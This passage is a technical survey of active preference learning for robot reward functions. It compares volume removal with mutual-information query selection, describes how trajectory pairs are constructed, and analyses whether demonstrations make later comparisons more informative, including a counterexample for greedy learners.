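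Finally, the simulated people cared only about features that the learner could measure. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) tests DemPref when this is not the case. 500 simulated people each gave a robot arm one demonstration and answered ten comparisons. When DemPref lacked one of the three relevant features, its performance got worse as people answered more questions, because it treated their answers as evidence about the two features it had. Neither objective can prevent this, since both score a question only by what its answer could reveal about the features the learner has.

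### The missing comparison from a demonstration prior

The head-to-head tests appear to have started without demonstrations. The 2019 paper mentions them only as a possible extension, and the 2020 article states that its experiments use a uniform prior unless otherwise noted. Its section comparing the objectives notes no exception. The experiments that did use demonstrations asked different questions:

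| Experiment | Starting belief | Objective | What it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head simulations and user studies | Uniform | Both | Volume removal and mutual information |
| Simulations by Palan and colleagues | Zero, one or three demonstrations | Volume removal | Numbers of demonstrations |
| DemPref study with the Fetch robot | One demonstration | Volume removal | DemPref and demonstrations alone |
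| Order test in the 2020 article | Uniform or one demonstration | Mutual information | Demonstration first, last or not at all |

No row compares the two objectives starting from the same demonstration prior. We can't make that comparison by combining rows either, because the experiments differ in their tasks, reward weights and ways of generating questions.

A demonstration prior breaks the initial tie between pairs, which could reduce the early advantage, but it also makes near-ties more common among the balanced pairs, which could increase it. With the default β of 0.02 for demonstrations and features scaled to a variance of 1, a single demonstration would usually change the belief so little that the results should resemble those from a uniform start. The effect of a stronger prior is harder to predict, especially if the prior favours the wrong weights.

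Some evidence suggests that volume removal can produce poor questions after a demonstration too. Palan and colleagues warned that both trajectories in a DemPref query could be uninformative, making it harder for people to give useful answers and slowing learning significantly. They attributed this to the optimisation rather than the objective. In the DemPref study with the Fetch robot, one participant found it "tricky to understand/infer what the preferences were [asking]". This is a single comment, and the study had no mutual-information condition for comparison.

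The missing test should require little new software, because APReL, the library by Bıyık and colleagues, includes both objectives and lets the designer start with or without demonstrations. An informative test would give both learners the same demonstrations, vary β and the quality of the demonstrations, and include simulated people whose answers depart from the assumed choice model.

### Replications and later evidence

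Much of the later literature relies on the original comparison instead of repeating it. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* adopts mutual information because the 2019 paper found it consistently better. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) calls it the state-of-the-art method and cites its advantage in alignment and in predicting held-back answers. The paper also argues that reducing uncertainty about the weights may be the wrong goal for some applications, but it doesn't dispute that mutual information reduces that uncertainty well.

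The 2026 study by Zhou and Biyik is the closest thing to a replication. It compared the objectives and extended the original finding to neural-network rewards. However, Biyik also led the 2019 work, so the study isn't independent, and its learners started from a few labelled comparisons, not from demonstrations.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by another group, modelled the reward with a Gaussian process in its Driver experiment. The researchers sampled 200 reward functions, found a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each, and let the learner compare any two policies, which gives 19,900 pairs. Over 30 random seeds, the learner found a better policy with fewer questions using the paper's objective than using the alternatives, but the lead over pure information gain was small.

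This is evidence that mutual information works well in Driver, but it is a weak test of the fault in volume removal. Each option was a good drive under some plausible reward, so the set probably contained fewer near-ties than a pool of random movements. Preparing options this way may already remove some of the questions that made volume removal do badly in 2019.

In *INQUIRE*, Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues let the robot choose whether to ask for a demonstration, a comparison or a correction, depending on what it has learned so far. They report more robust performance across tasks than existing methods. Their evaluation concerns the choice between types of feedback, so it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing volume removal with mutual information.

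In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) studied what people infer about a robot from its questions, which the original ratings of ease didn't cover. A robot that asks only about what it doesn't know can appear to have learned nothing. Bıyık and colleagues accept this criticism in the 2020 article, noting that questions chosen by mutual information may be easy to answer but still mislead people about what the robot has learned. Habibian and colleagues' method chooses questions that also show what the robot has learned, and in their tests the robot learned as quickly as with the leading methods.

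## Constructing the trajectories to compare in continuous spaces

Both objectives score pairs of trajectories, but a robot can move in infinitely many ways, so the learner needs a way to find pairs to score. Sadigh and colleagues searched for a high-scoring pair by optimising the robot's controls directly, an approach called query synthesis. Later methods choose pairs from pools of trajectories prepared in advance, or plan a trajectory for each of several plausible sets of reward weights.

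### The optimisation problem

Consider a car that shares a road with one other car. Each question has a scenario and two responses to it. The scenario is the starting state x₀ of both cars and the other car's actions, v. The responses are two control sequences for the first car, u_A and u_B. Because both trajectories have the same scenario, the person compares only how the first car drives. The learner solves

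maximise score(ψ) over x₀, v, u_A and u_B, where ψ = Φ(ξ_A) − Φ(ξ_B)

subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, vₜ) for both trajectories

The dynamics function f gives the next state from the current state and the actions, so the later states aren't separate variables. The controls must also stay within their physical limits.

In Sadigh's driving simulation, trajectories lasted five steps. Suppose each car has two controls, steering and acceleration, and four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. The starting state contributes 8 variables, the other car's actions contribute 10, and each of the two responses adds 10, for a total of 38. Trying just three values of each variable would mean scoring about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ questions. A seven-jointed arm that moves for 50 steps needs 700 variables for its two control sequences alone.

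### One round of the search

1. The learner draws samples of the reward weights from its current belief.
2. It picks initial values for all the variables.
3. It simulates both control sequences, computes the features of the two trajectories and subtracts them to get ψ.
4. It scores the pair by averaging over the weight samples.
5. It computes the gradient, which is how much the score would change with each variable, and adjusts the variables to raise the score.
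6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the score stops rising. It then returns to step 2 to try other initial values, and after several such restarts it keeps the best pair it has found.

The learner computes the gradient with the chain rule. Suppose one feature is the car's average speed over five one-second steps. Raising the first acceleration by 0.1 metres per second squared raises all five speeds, and therefore the average, by 0.1 metres per second. Raising the last acceleration by the same amount affects only the final speed, so the average rises by 0.02. The learner multiplies these effects by how much the score changes with ψ and adds the results for all the features.

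Sadigh and colleagues used a quasi-Newton method for step 5. Such methods estimate the curvature of the score from recent changes in its gradient, which lets them choose better steps than they could from the gradient alone. If the simulator doesn't provide gradients, the learner can estimate them by changing one variable at a time and simulating again. That takes at least 38 extra simulations per gradient in the car example and 700 for the arm.

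### Why good questions are hard to find

The search can stop at a local optimum, a pair that no small change improves although better pairs exist elsewhere. Mutual information has this problem even if the dynamics and features are linear. Suppose the controls (u_A, u_B) have a positive score. Swapping the options gives the same question, so (u_B, u_A) has the same score. Halfway between them, both options use the average of u_A and u_B, so they are identical and the score is zero. The score therefore has at least two peaks with a valley between them. These two peaks are equally high, but others can differ in height, and a search that only accepts improvements can't move from a low peak to a higher one.

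Identical options are also a bad starting point. Their score is the minimum possible for mutual information and the maximum possible for volume removal, so the gradient is zero under both objectives. A learner that starts both sequences from the demonstration would never move away from it unless it first made the sequences different, for instance by adding random changes.

Some features provide no useful gradient. For example, slightly changing a toss usually leaves the number of flips the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Designers can replace such features with smooth ones. To penalise driving near the edge of the road, Sadigh used a feature proportional to exp(−c d²), where d is the distance to the edge. This only partly solves the problem, because the gradient can still almost disappear a few metres from the edge. If c is 1 and d is in metres, the exponential is 0.37 at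 one metre but 0.0001 at three.

The highest-scoring trajectories can also look strange. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) points out that information objectives do not directly favour realistic trajectories. A sudden swerve may produce a large feature difference between two trajectories even though nobody would want either one.

The search also keeps people waiting. In the DemPref study with the Fetch robot, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, so 15 questions took about 11 minutes. Several participants complained, and one wrote, "I wish it was faster to generate the preference [queries]". Palan and colleagues report that participants struggled to control the robot but did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use than the method that needed five demonstrations (p = 0.297).

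Despite these problems, synthesis recovered the true weights significantly better than two alternatives in Sadigh's driving simulation. The first was to sample two weight vectors from the belief, plan the best drive for each and ask about that pair without scoring it. The second was to score a sampled set of questions and ask the highest-scoring one. Synthesis had a much larger lead over the first.

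Sadigh also tested a learner that could choose any feature difference without finding trajectories that produce it. Choosing questions still helped, but synthesizing them no longer beat picking from a sampled set. With only five features, samples covered the space well and the search couldn't get stuck. The main difficulty is therefore turning a useful feature difference into drives the car can perform.

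### Pools of prepared trajectories

A learner can avoid this search by generating trajectories before the session. Bıyık and Sadigh sampled 500,000 pairs, computed ψ once for each pair and reused the results for every question in every experiment. They also fixed the other agents' actions to make the trajectories more realistic. With four features, the pool takes up about 16 megabytes. The learner still has to score the pairs after each answer, but it needs no further simulation and always finds the best pair in the pool.

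But random controls rarely produce good behaviour. Suppose a good drive requires each of ten control values to fall in the correct third of its range. About one random drive in 59,000 would qualify, so a million drives would include around 17 good ones. If the learner pairs the drives at random, the chance that any of the 500,000 pairs contains two good drives is about 1 in 7,000. The 17 good drives could form 136 pairs with each other, but the learner would first have to identify the good drives.

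Longer tasks can also make comparisons between random trajectories less informative. If a feature is an average over independent random steps, its spread shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so going from 5 steps to 500 makes typical feature differences ten times smaller. When differences are small, mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of the reward difference, so it falls by a factor of about 100. Rescaling the features to a fixed variance restores the calculated mutual information, but only by assuming that people are ten times more sensitive to the original differences.

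A pool made before the demonstration also can't include pairs chosen to separate the reward functions that the demonstration leaves plausible. The demonstration prior only changes which of the existing pairs score highest.

### When the learner can calculate the best pair

In some settings, the learner can calculate a good question almost directly. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) represents a person's taste as a point in space and assumes that the person prefers whichever item is closer to that point. In its choice model, answers are unreliable when the two items are nearly identical or very far apart.

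If the belief is Gaussian, the Info-Synth method places the two items on opposite sides of the belief's mean, so by symmetry both answers are equally likely. It separates the items along the direction in which the person's taste is most uncertain, and finds the best distance between them with a one-dimensional search. For 1,000 samples in four dimensions, this takes about 16,000 operations, ignoring constant factors, while scoring 500,000 pairs takes 2 billion.

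The researchers used Info-Synth to tune the gains of a simulated wheeled robot's controller, which determine how strongly it corrects errors. The robot tracked paths best with Info-Synth's gains in all their experiments, although gains found by searching a pool did about as well in some. When the learner must use existing items, they first filter for pairs close to the calculated optimum and score only those. On a dataset of text summaries, this was about as accurate as scoring every pair and took much less time.

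Whole trajectories are harder to construct, because the learner can calculate a useful ψ without knowing which controls would produce it. Adjusting a controller's gains avoids this problem, since every setting produces a trajectory that obeys the dynamics.

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) also generates trajectories with controllers. It uses model predictive control, in which a robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Each question compares the latest learned controller with an alternative, such as one from an earlier round, starting from the same state. If learning goes well, the person should predictably prefer the latest controller, so these questions may be better for checking progress than for reducing uncertainty.

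### Batches trade more questions for less waiting

Selecting several questions at once also reduces waiting. Suppose each search and belief update takes 45 seconds. A person who answers 20 questions one at a time waits 15 minutes in total. Batching might raise the number of questions needed to 30, because the learner chooses each batch before receiving any of its answers. But if the learner can prepare ten questions in the same 45 seconds, the person waits only three times, for just over two minutes in total. When the goal is to learn a group's preferences, different people can answer the questions in parallel.

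The questions in a batch have to differ. Asking pair 2 from the earlier arm example once gives 0.87 bits, but asking it twice gives only 0.96 bits, not 1.74. Continuous optimisation tends to produce near-duplicate questions because a slightly changed question has almost the same score. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore construct batches from their pool.

The successive elimination method starts with the 200 highest-scoring pairs. It finds the two whose feature differences are closest, removes the one with the lower score and repeats until ten remain. The highest-scoring pair always survives, so asking the whole batch is at least as good as asking about that pair alone. But removing similar pairs doesn't add good trajectories to a pool that lacks them.

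### Keeping the demonstration as an answer

Palan and colleagues proposed a different remedy for poor questions, called iterated correction. The learner generates two new trajectories and shows them alongside the person's demonstration. The person ranks all three, and their favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. If there are several demonstrations, the learner stores them all and picks one at random for each question.

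The ranking model is Plackett–Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of softmax choices. The person picks the best of three, then the better of the remaining two:

P(1st, 2nd, 3rd) = [e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂) + e^(βR₃))] × [e^(βR₂) / (e^(βR₂) + e^(βR₃))]

With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and β = 1, the person ranks all three correctly with probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49 and completely reverses the order with probability 0.02. The learner chooses the new trajectories by applying the cautious form of volume removal to all six possible rankings.

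Ranking three options can give up to 2.58 bits of information, compared with at most 1.58 for choosing the best one. Palan and colleagues compared the two methods in Driver and Lunar Lander, without demonstrations or iterated correction. Rankings led to faster learning with both three and five options, and ranking three was as good as choosing the best of five, which gives at most 2.32 bits. However, the people were simulated and didn't get tired, and ranking five long trajectories would be much more work for a real person.

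To test iterated correction, the researchers generated 100 demonstrations and used the best and the worst. Each learner started with one of these and asked 25 questions. The table shows how many questions the standard method needed to match ten with iterated correction:

| Task | Poor demonstration | Good demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Well over 25 | About 20 |
| Lunar Lander | About 20 | About 15 |

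The improvement was significant in every case except Lunar Lander with a good demonstration. Palan and colleagues explain that volume removal searches for varied trajectories, so it rarely generates the small changes needed to improve a good demonstration, which is harder to beat than a poor one.

Which directions the questions test may also matter. Under the short formula for the prior, the pairs that score highest on volume removal differ only in directions the demonstration did not constrain. Comparing new trajectories with the demonstration can also test the demonstrated direction, where a poor demonstration misleads the learner most.

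Part of the benefit probably comes from the rankings themselves. If the standard learner asked the usual two-way questions, 20 answers could provide at most 20 bits, while ten rankings of three trajectories could provide almost 26. A fairer test would have both learners ask for rankings of three trajectories and vary only whether the demonstration was one of them. The study with the physical robot didn't use iterated correction, so it doesn't show whether people find these questions easier.

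### Penalising implausible trajectories

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, consider a learner that doesn't know the dynamics in advance. Their method, ReQueST, first records the results of random actions and trains a model to predict them. It then optimises hypothetical trajectories τ in this model, using the formula

maximise J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

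J measures how useful the trajectory would be for learning. The second term penalises unlikely starting states and transitions, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Suppose one trajectory has J = 2.0 and log p = −10, while another has J = 1.2 and log p = −3. At λ = 0, the learner selects the first. At λ = 0.2, their totals are 0 and 0.6, so it selects the second.

In each round, ReQueST generates one trajectory for each of four purposes:

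- **Uncertainty:** an ensemble of reward networks disagrees about the behaviour.
- **High predicted reward:** the person can catch behaviour that the model wrongly considers good.
- **Low predicted reward:** the person can check whether the model recognises unsafe behaviour.
- **Novelty:** the behaviour differs from the examples that the person has already labelled.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing two trajectories. Reddy and colleagues say that comparisons could also work.

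Simulated people then taught ReQueST to navigate and to drive a racing car from images. Its final performance was at least twice that of the baselines in new environments with different starting states. In the navigation task, it correctly classified all the unsafe states and produced an agent that never visited them. The baselines didn't learn about any of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The learner could explore dangerous behaviour safely because that behaviour happened only inside the model.

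The realism penalty measures whether an action would have the predicted effect, but not whether anyone would choose that action. A car spinning in circles can incur little penalty if the model predicts the spin accurately. Reddy and colleagues mention that safe expert demonstrations could replace the random data. To discourage strange driving, the model would also need to predict which actions people choose.

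### Planning for sampled reward weights

The learner can get more purposeful trajectories by planning for plausible reward weights. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* uses a simple rule to select two weight vectors that are both likely and far apart, by maximising

p(ωᵢ) p(ωⱼ) + μ‖ωᵢ − ωⱼ‖

Here μ sets how much distance matters relative to probability. This approach resembles the unscored alternative in Sadigh's simulation, but chooses the two vectors more carefully.

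*CRED* uses the information score again. Its learner samples many weight vectors from the belief and keeps a smaller set of vectors that point in different directions. It plans a trajectory for each vector it keeps, then scores every pair of trajectories by mutual information. Keeping ten vectors requires ten planning runs and gives 45 pairs.

An outer loop searches for an environment in which these trajectories differ informatively. If every plausible route crosses the same kind of ground, comparing routes can't show whether the person prefers grass or asphalt, but changing the ground can make the comparison informative. The 2017 method already varied the starting state and the other car's actions, but it relied on gradients. *CRED* uses Bayesian optimisation, which doesn't need them. It fits a Gaussian process to the information gains found so far, then tries an environment with a high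 predicted gain or high uncertainty.

The researchers tested the method with ten simulated people in each of three tasks:

- In Lunar Lander, the learner varied the wind and trained a policy by reinforcement learning for each set of weights.
- In a tabletop task, an arm carried coffee past objects such as a laptop and a phone. The learner varied their positions, which a neural network summarised in 20 numbers.
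- In a navigation task, a robot delivered food through a street network taken from a real map. The learner varied the surfaces of the streets.

The final correlation between the true and learned rewards, measured over a grid of feature values, was 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 in the tabletop task and 0.906 in navigation. It passed 0.95 within four questions in Lunar Lander and within ten in the tabletop task. Two alternative methods had lower final correlations in all three. One chose questions by mutual information from random trajectories. The other planned for the average of the belief, took random actions 25% of the time, and levelled off at about 0.6.

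Removing either the environment search or the planning for sampled weights slowed learning or worsened the final result. Choosing environments at random was usually worse than searching for them, but in navigation, random trajectories in random environments remained competitive. These trajectories didn't have to reach the destination, so their features could vary more.

In a study with 25 people, each participant answered six questions per task for each of three methods. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as avoiding electronics on the table, so they could compare the learned reward with a known one. The table gives the medians:

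| Measure | *CRED* | Random trajectories and environments | Planning for the average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Reward correlation, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (out of 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

All of *CRED*'s advantages were significant except its lead over random trajectories in tabletop accuracy. People also found its questions easier, although random trajectories had done well with simulated people in navigation. Simulated people can compare two aimless routes as easily as two sensible ones, so simulations may not show this benefit of planning.

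An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), suggests that planning alone may not be enough. In it, the learner trained on one grid of terrain and was tested on three others. With the environment search, the final policies earned 0.7% less reward than the best possible. Without it, planning for sampled weights fell 4.5% short, about the same as random trajectories at 4.4%. On street maps, planning alone fell 1.7% short and random trajectories only 0.3%, though the results varied widely between runs.

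The main drawback is the amount of computation. If the learner plans for ten weight vectors in each of 20 environments, one question requires 200 planning runs. A route planner might do this quickly, but Tung and colleagues acknowledge that training a policy for every sample can take a long time. They suggest running the training in parallel, or starting from one policy that the learner can quickly adapt.

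### Trajectories written by language models

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate trajectories before learning begins. The model writes a plan for the task and turns each step into code. Running the code with different starting positions and settings, such as the height of approach, produces varied trajectories. This is more reliable than asking the model to write hundreds of joint positions.

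The learner compares these attempts with trajectories from its own exploration. Early in training, the robot's movements are nearly all poor, so two of them can be impossible to rank. A purposeful attempt gives the comparison a useful reference point. Wang and colleagues don't assume the generated attempt is better, whereas an earlier method always treated the language model's version as preferred.

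The language model also creates comparisons during training. When one trajectory is clearly better, the model picks a step that seems to explain why and changes it slightly to make the trajectory worse, for example by delaying the gripper. Because the rest of the trajectory stays almost the same, the comparison shows which step mattered. An extra training term encourages the reward network to change its score for the altered step while scoring the other steps much as before.

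Language and vision models also supply the preference labels, so people don't have to answer any questions. The researchers tested the system on two simulated walking tasks and six manipulation tasks, with five runs each, mainly using GPT-4o. It outperformed the other methods that relied on such models for labels and came close to a learner with perfect labels, which it beat on two tasks. Removing the initial trajectories slowed learning at first but led to a similar final level, while removing the edited trajectories made final performance much worse.

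The initial trajectories also reduced how often the models couldn't choose, but this doesn't show that people would find the questions easier. A trajectory may match a model's criteria for good behaviour even though a person would reject it. The edited trajectories carry a similar risk, because the same language model makes a trajectory worse and checks that it is worse.

The generated trajectories could still be useful for questions to people, especially if no demonstration is available. Switching to the smaller GPT-4o-mini made the trajectories 94% cheaper, but performance fell by 16–26%.

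### Planning from a demonstration prior

All the experiments in *CRED* start from a uniform belief. With three features, only one sampled weight vector in eight has the right sign for all of them. Even if everyone wants the arm to stay near the goal, low and clear of the block, most early plans would do the opposite of at least one of these. Only one random pair in 64 would have the right signs for both options. A good demonstration makes the right signs more likely, so more plans will be sensible.

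We can put a limit on how bad a plan can be. Let ξ_ω be the best trajectory for sampled weights ω, and let ξ* be the best for the person's true weights ω*. Since ξ_ω is at least as good as ξ* under ω, the person's loss from getting ξ_ω satisfies

ω* · Φ(ξ*) − ω* · Φ(ξ_ω) ≤ (ω* − ω) · (Φ(ξ*) − Φ(ξ_ω))

If the two weight vectors are 0.2 apart and the feature difference has length 5, the loss is at most 1. A prior concentrated near the true weights therefore produces competent trajectories.

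Planning also makes the questions relevant. Under ω, the trajectory planned for ω is at least as good as the one planned for ω′, and under ω′ the reverse is true. So neither trajectory can be strictly better under both candidates, as often happens with random movements. The two trajectories can still have nearly equal reward under each candidate, or be identical, so the learner has to score the pair. If the demonstration has already shown that the person wants the arm low and near the goal, the remaining differences will mostly be in how to trade off these aims.

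This benefit depends on the strength of the prior. The weak prior from the earlier example, which favours one direction over its opposite by 7.4 to 1, still produces many sampled weights with the wrong signs. Selecting weights that point in different directions can then bring the strangest plans back into the questions. A stronger prior avoids this, but does more harm if it is wrong.

Comparing only competent plans can also miss some of what the person cares about. If every planned drive stays in the middle of the lane, no comparison will show how much the person dislikes leaving it. That preference may matter later, when an obstacle forces the car to leave the lane or brake hard. Changing the environment can expose this trade-off earlier. Including some bad trajectories, as ReQueST does, can also show what the person wants to avoid.

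Finally, the learner can only plan for weights that it has sampled. In the earlier case, three misleading demonstrations raised the odds against the true weights to 403 to 1. A set of 100 samples then has a 78% chance of containing none that represent the true weights, while a set of 1,000 has an 8% chance. Drawing more samples takes little time compared with planning, and selecting samples whose weights point in different directions makes the learner more likely to keep a rare one that disagrees with the rest.

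## Does a demonstration prior make each comparison more informative?

A demonstration can help the learner construct sensible trajectories to compare. In the 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues also say that questions chosen using a prior are "more incisive" than questions chosen from scratch. This could mean that the same question yields more bits after a demonstration, that the best available question does, or that the learner needs fewer questions to reach a given accuracy. Only the third claim has good support. On average, a demonstration can't make a fixed question more informative, and it may make the best available question more or less informative, depending on what the learner can ask.

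### The same question after a demonstration

Take a fixed question, and write D for the demonstrations and q for the answer. The chain rule for mutual information splits what ω and D together reveal about the answer in two ways:

I(q; ω, D) = I(ω; q) + I(q; D | ω)

I(q; ω, D) = I(q; D) + I(ω; q | D)

The learner's model assumes that a person's answer depends on their reward weights and not on what they happened to demonstrate. Once ω is given, the demonstrations reveal nothing more about the answer, so I(q; D | ω) = 0. Setting the two lines equal gives

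I(ω; q | D) = I(ω; q) − I(q; D)

The left side is the question's value after the demonstrations, averaged over the demonstrations the person might give. The last term can't be negative, so demonstrations can't raise this average. They lower it by exactly as much as they reveal about the question's answer.

Suppose a question splits the learner's belief in half and people never make mistakes, so the question is worth 1 bit. If a demonstration lets the learner predict the answer with 90% accuracy, the question is worth only 0.47 bits, because the demonstration has already provided the other 0.53.

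A particular demonstration can make a comparison more informative, even though demonstrations make it less informative on average. Suppose the learner gives candidate X a probability of 90% and candidate Y 10%, so a noise-free question that separates them provides 0.47 bits on average. If the person then gives a demonstration that is nine times as likely under Y, the odds become even and the question provides a full bit. But if demonstrations point to the right candidate 90% of the time, the learner should expect such a demonstration only 18% of the time. Otherwise the demonstration favors X, and the question provides only about 0.1 bits. Averaged over both cases, the information from the question drops from 0.47 to 0.26 bits.

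The result also depends on measuring value in bits. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves a general version for the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Under that rule, two signals that are independent given the truth are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Such signals are not always substitutes under the quadratic rule, which is based on squared errors.

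Suppose candidate Y has a probability of only 1%, and a demonstration and an answer each point to the right candidate 90% of the time. The answer provides 0.025 bits without the demonstration and 0.022 bits after it. But the answer reduces the expected squared error in the probability of Y about 4.5 times as much after the demonstration, because one piece of evidence for Y raises its probability to only 8%, while two raise it to 45%. A designer who scores the learner by squared error could therefore find that demonstrations make comparisons more valuable, even though the comparisons provide fewer bits.

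### The best question available

The learner doesn't have to ask the same question whatever the demonstration shows. Suppose four candidates are equally probable, with weights on three features proportional to

(1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, −1) and (0, −1, −1)

The first two care about feature 1 and want feature 3 high. The last two care about feature 2 and want feature 3 low. Suppose also that each pair in the pool differs only in feature 1 or only in feature 2, and that the differences are large enough that people who care about the feature answer almost without error.

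A question about feature 1 has a clear answer under the first two candidates, but either answer is equally likely under the other two. The learner's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the person's uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so the question provides 0.5 bits of information. A question about feature 2 provides the same amount.

Now a demonstration shows that the person wants feature 3 to be high. Only the first two candidates remain, so the question about feature 1 gives 1 bit of information and the question about feature 2 gives none. If the demonstration had shown that the person wants feature 3 to be low, these values would be swapped. In both cases, the best available question gives twice as much information as it did before the demonstration.

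This is consistent with the identity. A learner that committed to feature 1 in advance would still average 0.5 bits, getting 1 bit half the time and nothing otherwise. The improvement comes entirely from choosing the question after seeing the demonstration. If the demonstration is right only 90% of the time and the learner knows this, the better question gives 0.9 bits on average.

However, the example depends on a limited pool of pairs. A pair that differs in both feature 1 and feature 2 has a clear answer under every candidate and splits the candidates two against two, so it provides 1 bit of information without any demonstration. A pair that differs in feature 3 also provides 1 bit. A two-way question cannot provide more than 1 bit, so if the learner can construct such pairs, a demonstration cannot make its best question more informative.

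In the arm task, a demonstration prior can even make the best question less informative. This example starts with four equally probable candidates: the two from the earlier sections, (−0.8, −0.4, 0.4) and (−0.4, −0.8, 0.4), and their opposites. The learner can vary each distance by up to 10 centimetres. Its best first question compares a movement that is closer to the goal, lower and further from the block with one that is further from the goal, higher and closer to the block. The reward difference is +16 under the first two candidates and −16 under their opposites, so the question is worth almost exactly 1 bit.

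A demonstration that rules out the opposites makes this question uninformative. The best remaining question is pair 2, which trades goal distance against height and provides 0.87 bits, the same as before the demonstration. The learner now needs one question instead of two, although neither question has become more informative.

### The theorem that demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues prove a theorem about the order of the two stages. It holds that choosing comparisons after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as choosing them before. Write q* for the answers to questions chosen after the demonstrations and q̃ for the answers to questions chosen without them. The proof is one line:

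I(ω; D, q*) = I(ω; D) + I(ω; q* | D) ≥ I(ω; D) + I(ω; q̃ | D) = I(ω; D, q̃)

The equalities follow from the chain rule, so the proof depends on the inequality in the middle. That inequality holds for a single question because, whatever the person demonstrated, the learner picks the question with the highest mutual information under the resulting belief. A question chosen without using the demonstration can't have higher mutual information under that belief.

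With the limited pool in the four-candidate example, the learner that sees the demonstration first gets 1 bit from it and 1 bit from the question, which together identify the candidate. The learner that asks first has to guess which feature matters, so it has 1.5 bits on average after the demonstration arrives.

The argument relies on the learner being able to adapt its questions to the demonstration but not the demonstration to the answers. It doesn't use the idea that demonstrations are coarse and comparisons are fine. Bıyık and colleagues note this, and say that the theorem extends to any passive source of information followed by an active one.

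In explaining the theorem, they mistakenly write that a demonstration provides the same information gain whenever the person gives it. Swapping D and q in the identity above shows that a demonstration loses I(q; D) bits when it comes after an answer, just as an answer does when it comes after a demonstration. The loss is 0.53 bits in the 90% example. The proof doesn't depend on the mistaken claim, because the chain rule gives the same total in either order.

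### Where the proof breaks down

With several questions, the inequality requires the sequence chosen after the demonstration to be at least as good as the one chosen without it. An optimal sequence would meet this requirement, but the learner selects questions greedily, so its sequence may not. A small example shows that the inequality can then reverse.

Suppose people belong to two equally common groups, and a demonstration reveals which group a person is in. The learner can ask three questions, A, B and C. In the first group, people answer without error:

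| Candidate | Probability within the group | Answer to A | Answer to B | Answer to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1/6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1/6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | 1/2 | No | No | No |

The second group has the same four patterns of answers to B and C, but nobody in it cares about the feature that A varies, so they are equally likely to give either answer to A. Eight weight vectors over four features can produce this behaviour, with one feature for each question and one for the demonstration.

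The learner may ask two questions. If it sees the demonstration first and the person is in the first group, A provides 1 bit and B and C provide 0.92 bits each, so the greedy learner asks A first. A "no" identifies candidate 4, which makes the second question useless. A "yes" leaves three candidates, and one more question can't always identify the right one. On average, the two answers provide 1.46 bits, while B and C together would have identified the candidate every time and provided 1.79. For people in the second group, A provides no information, so the learner asks B and C and gets 1.79 bits.

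If the learner asks its questions before the demonstration, A is worth only 0.5 bits because half of all people would answer it at random. The learner therefore asks B and C, and the demonstration then reveals the group. The total is 2.79 bits, compared with 2.63 when the demonstration comes first and leads the learner to open with the less useful question.

The example is contrived and the loss is only 0.17 bits, but it disproves the theorem for greedy learners that ask more than one question, such as DemPref. Golovin and colleagues had already shown that greedy information gain can perform poorly when answers are noisy and the learner has to identify a group of hypotheses. In their later article on APReL, Bıyık and colleagues still describe starting with demonstrations as proved optimal, although APReL's methods are also greedy.

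The theorem does hold for a learner that plans the best adaptive sequence of questions. Seeing the demonstration early can't make it do worse, because it could always ignore the demonstration and ask what it would have asked anyway.

Even for a single question, the proof assumes that the demonstration prior is the correct posterior. DemPref's short formula doesn't guarantee this, because it omits the normaliser. Suppose that in the four-candidate example, a faulty prior makes the learner confident that feature 3 should be low when the person wants it high. The learner will ask about feature 2, which this person doesn't care about. The person's answer will therefore be random, and it will leave the learner almost certain of one of two wrong candidates.

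The proof also assumes that the same weights govern the demonstrations and the answers. Palan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people didn't want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they do. Even a perfect demonstration of such a person's own driving would mislead the learner about how they want the car to drive.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the demonstration is the same whenever it takes place. People who have watched 15 pairs of clips may have learned what the arm can do, and might then give a better demonstration than they would have at the start. The simulations can't show this possible advantage of asking comparison questions first, because simulated demonstrators don't learn.

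### How many comparisons one demonstration replaces

A demonstration can reduce the number of comparisons a learner needs even if it makes each one less informative. Suppose the learner has to remove 6 bits of uncertainty. If each comparison provides 0.3 bits, the learner needs 20 comparisons. If a demonstration first provides 3 bits but lowers the information from each comparison to 0.25 bits, the learner needs only 12.

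Palan and colleagues measured the saving in the simulations that varied the number of demonstrations. They report how many comparisons a learner without a demonstration needed to match the alignment score of a learner with one demonstration and ten comparisons:

| Task | Comparisons needed without a demonstration | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 | 20 |
| Lunar Lander | 35 | 25 |
| Fetch Reach | 20 | 10 |

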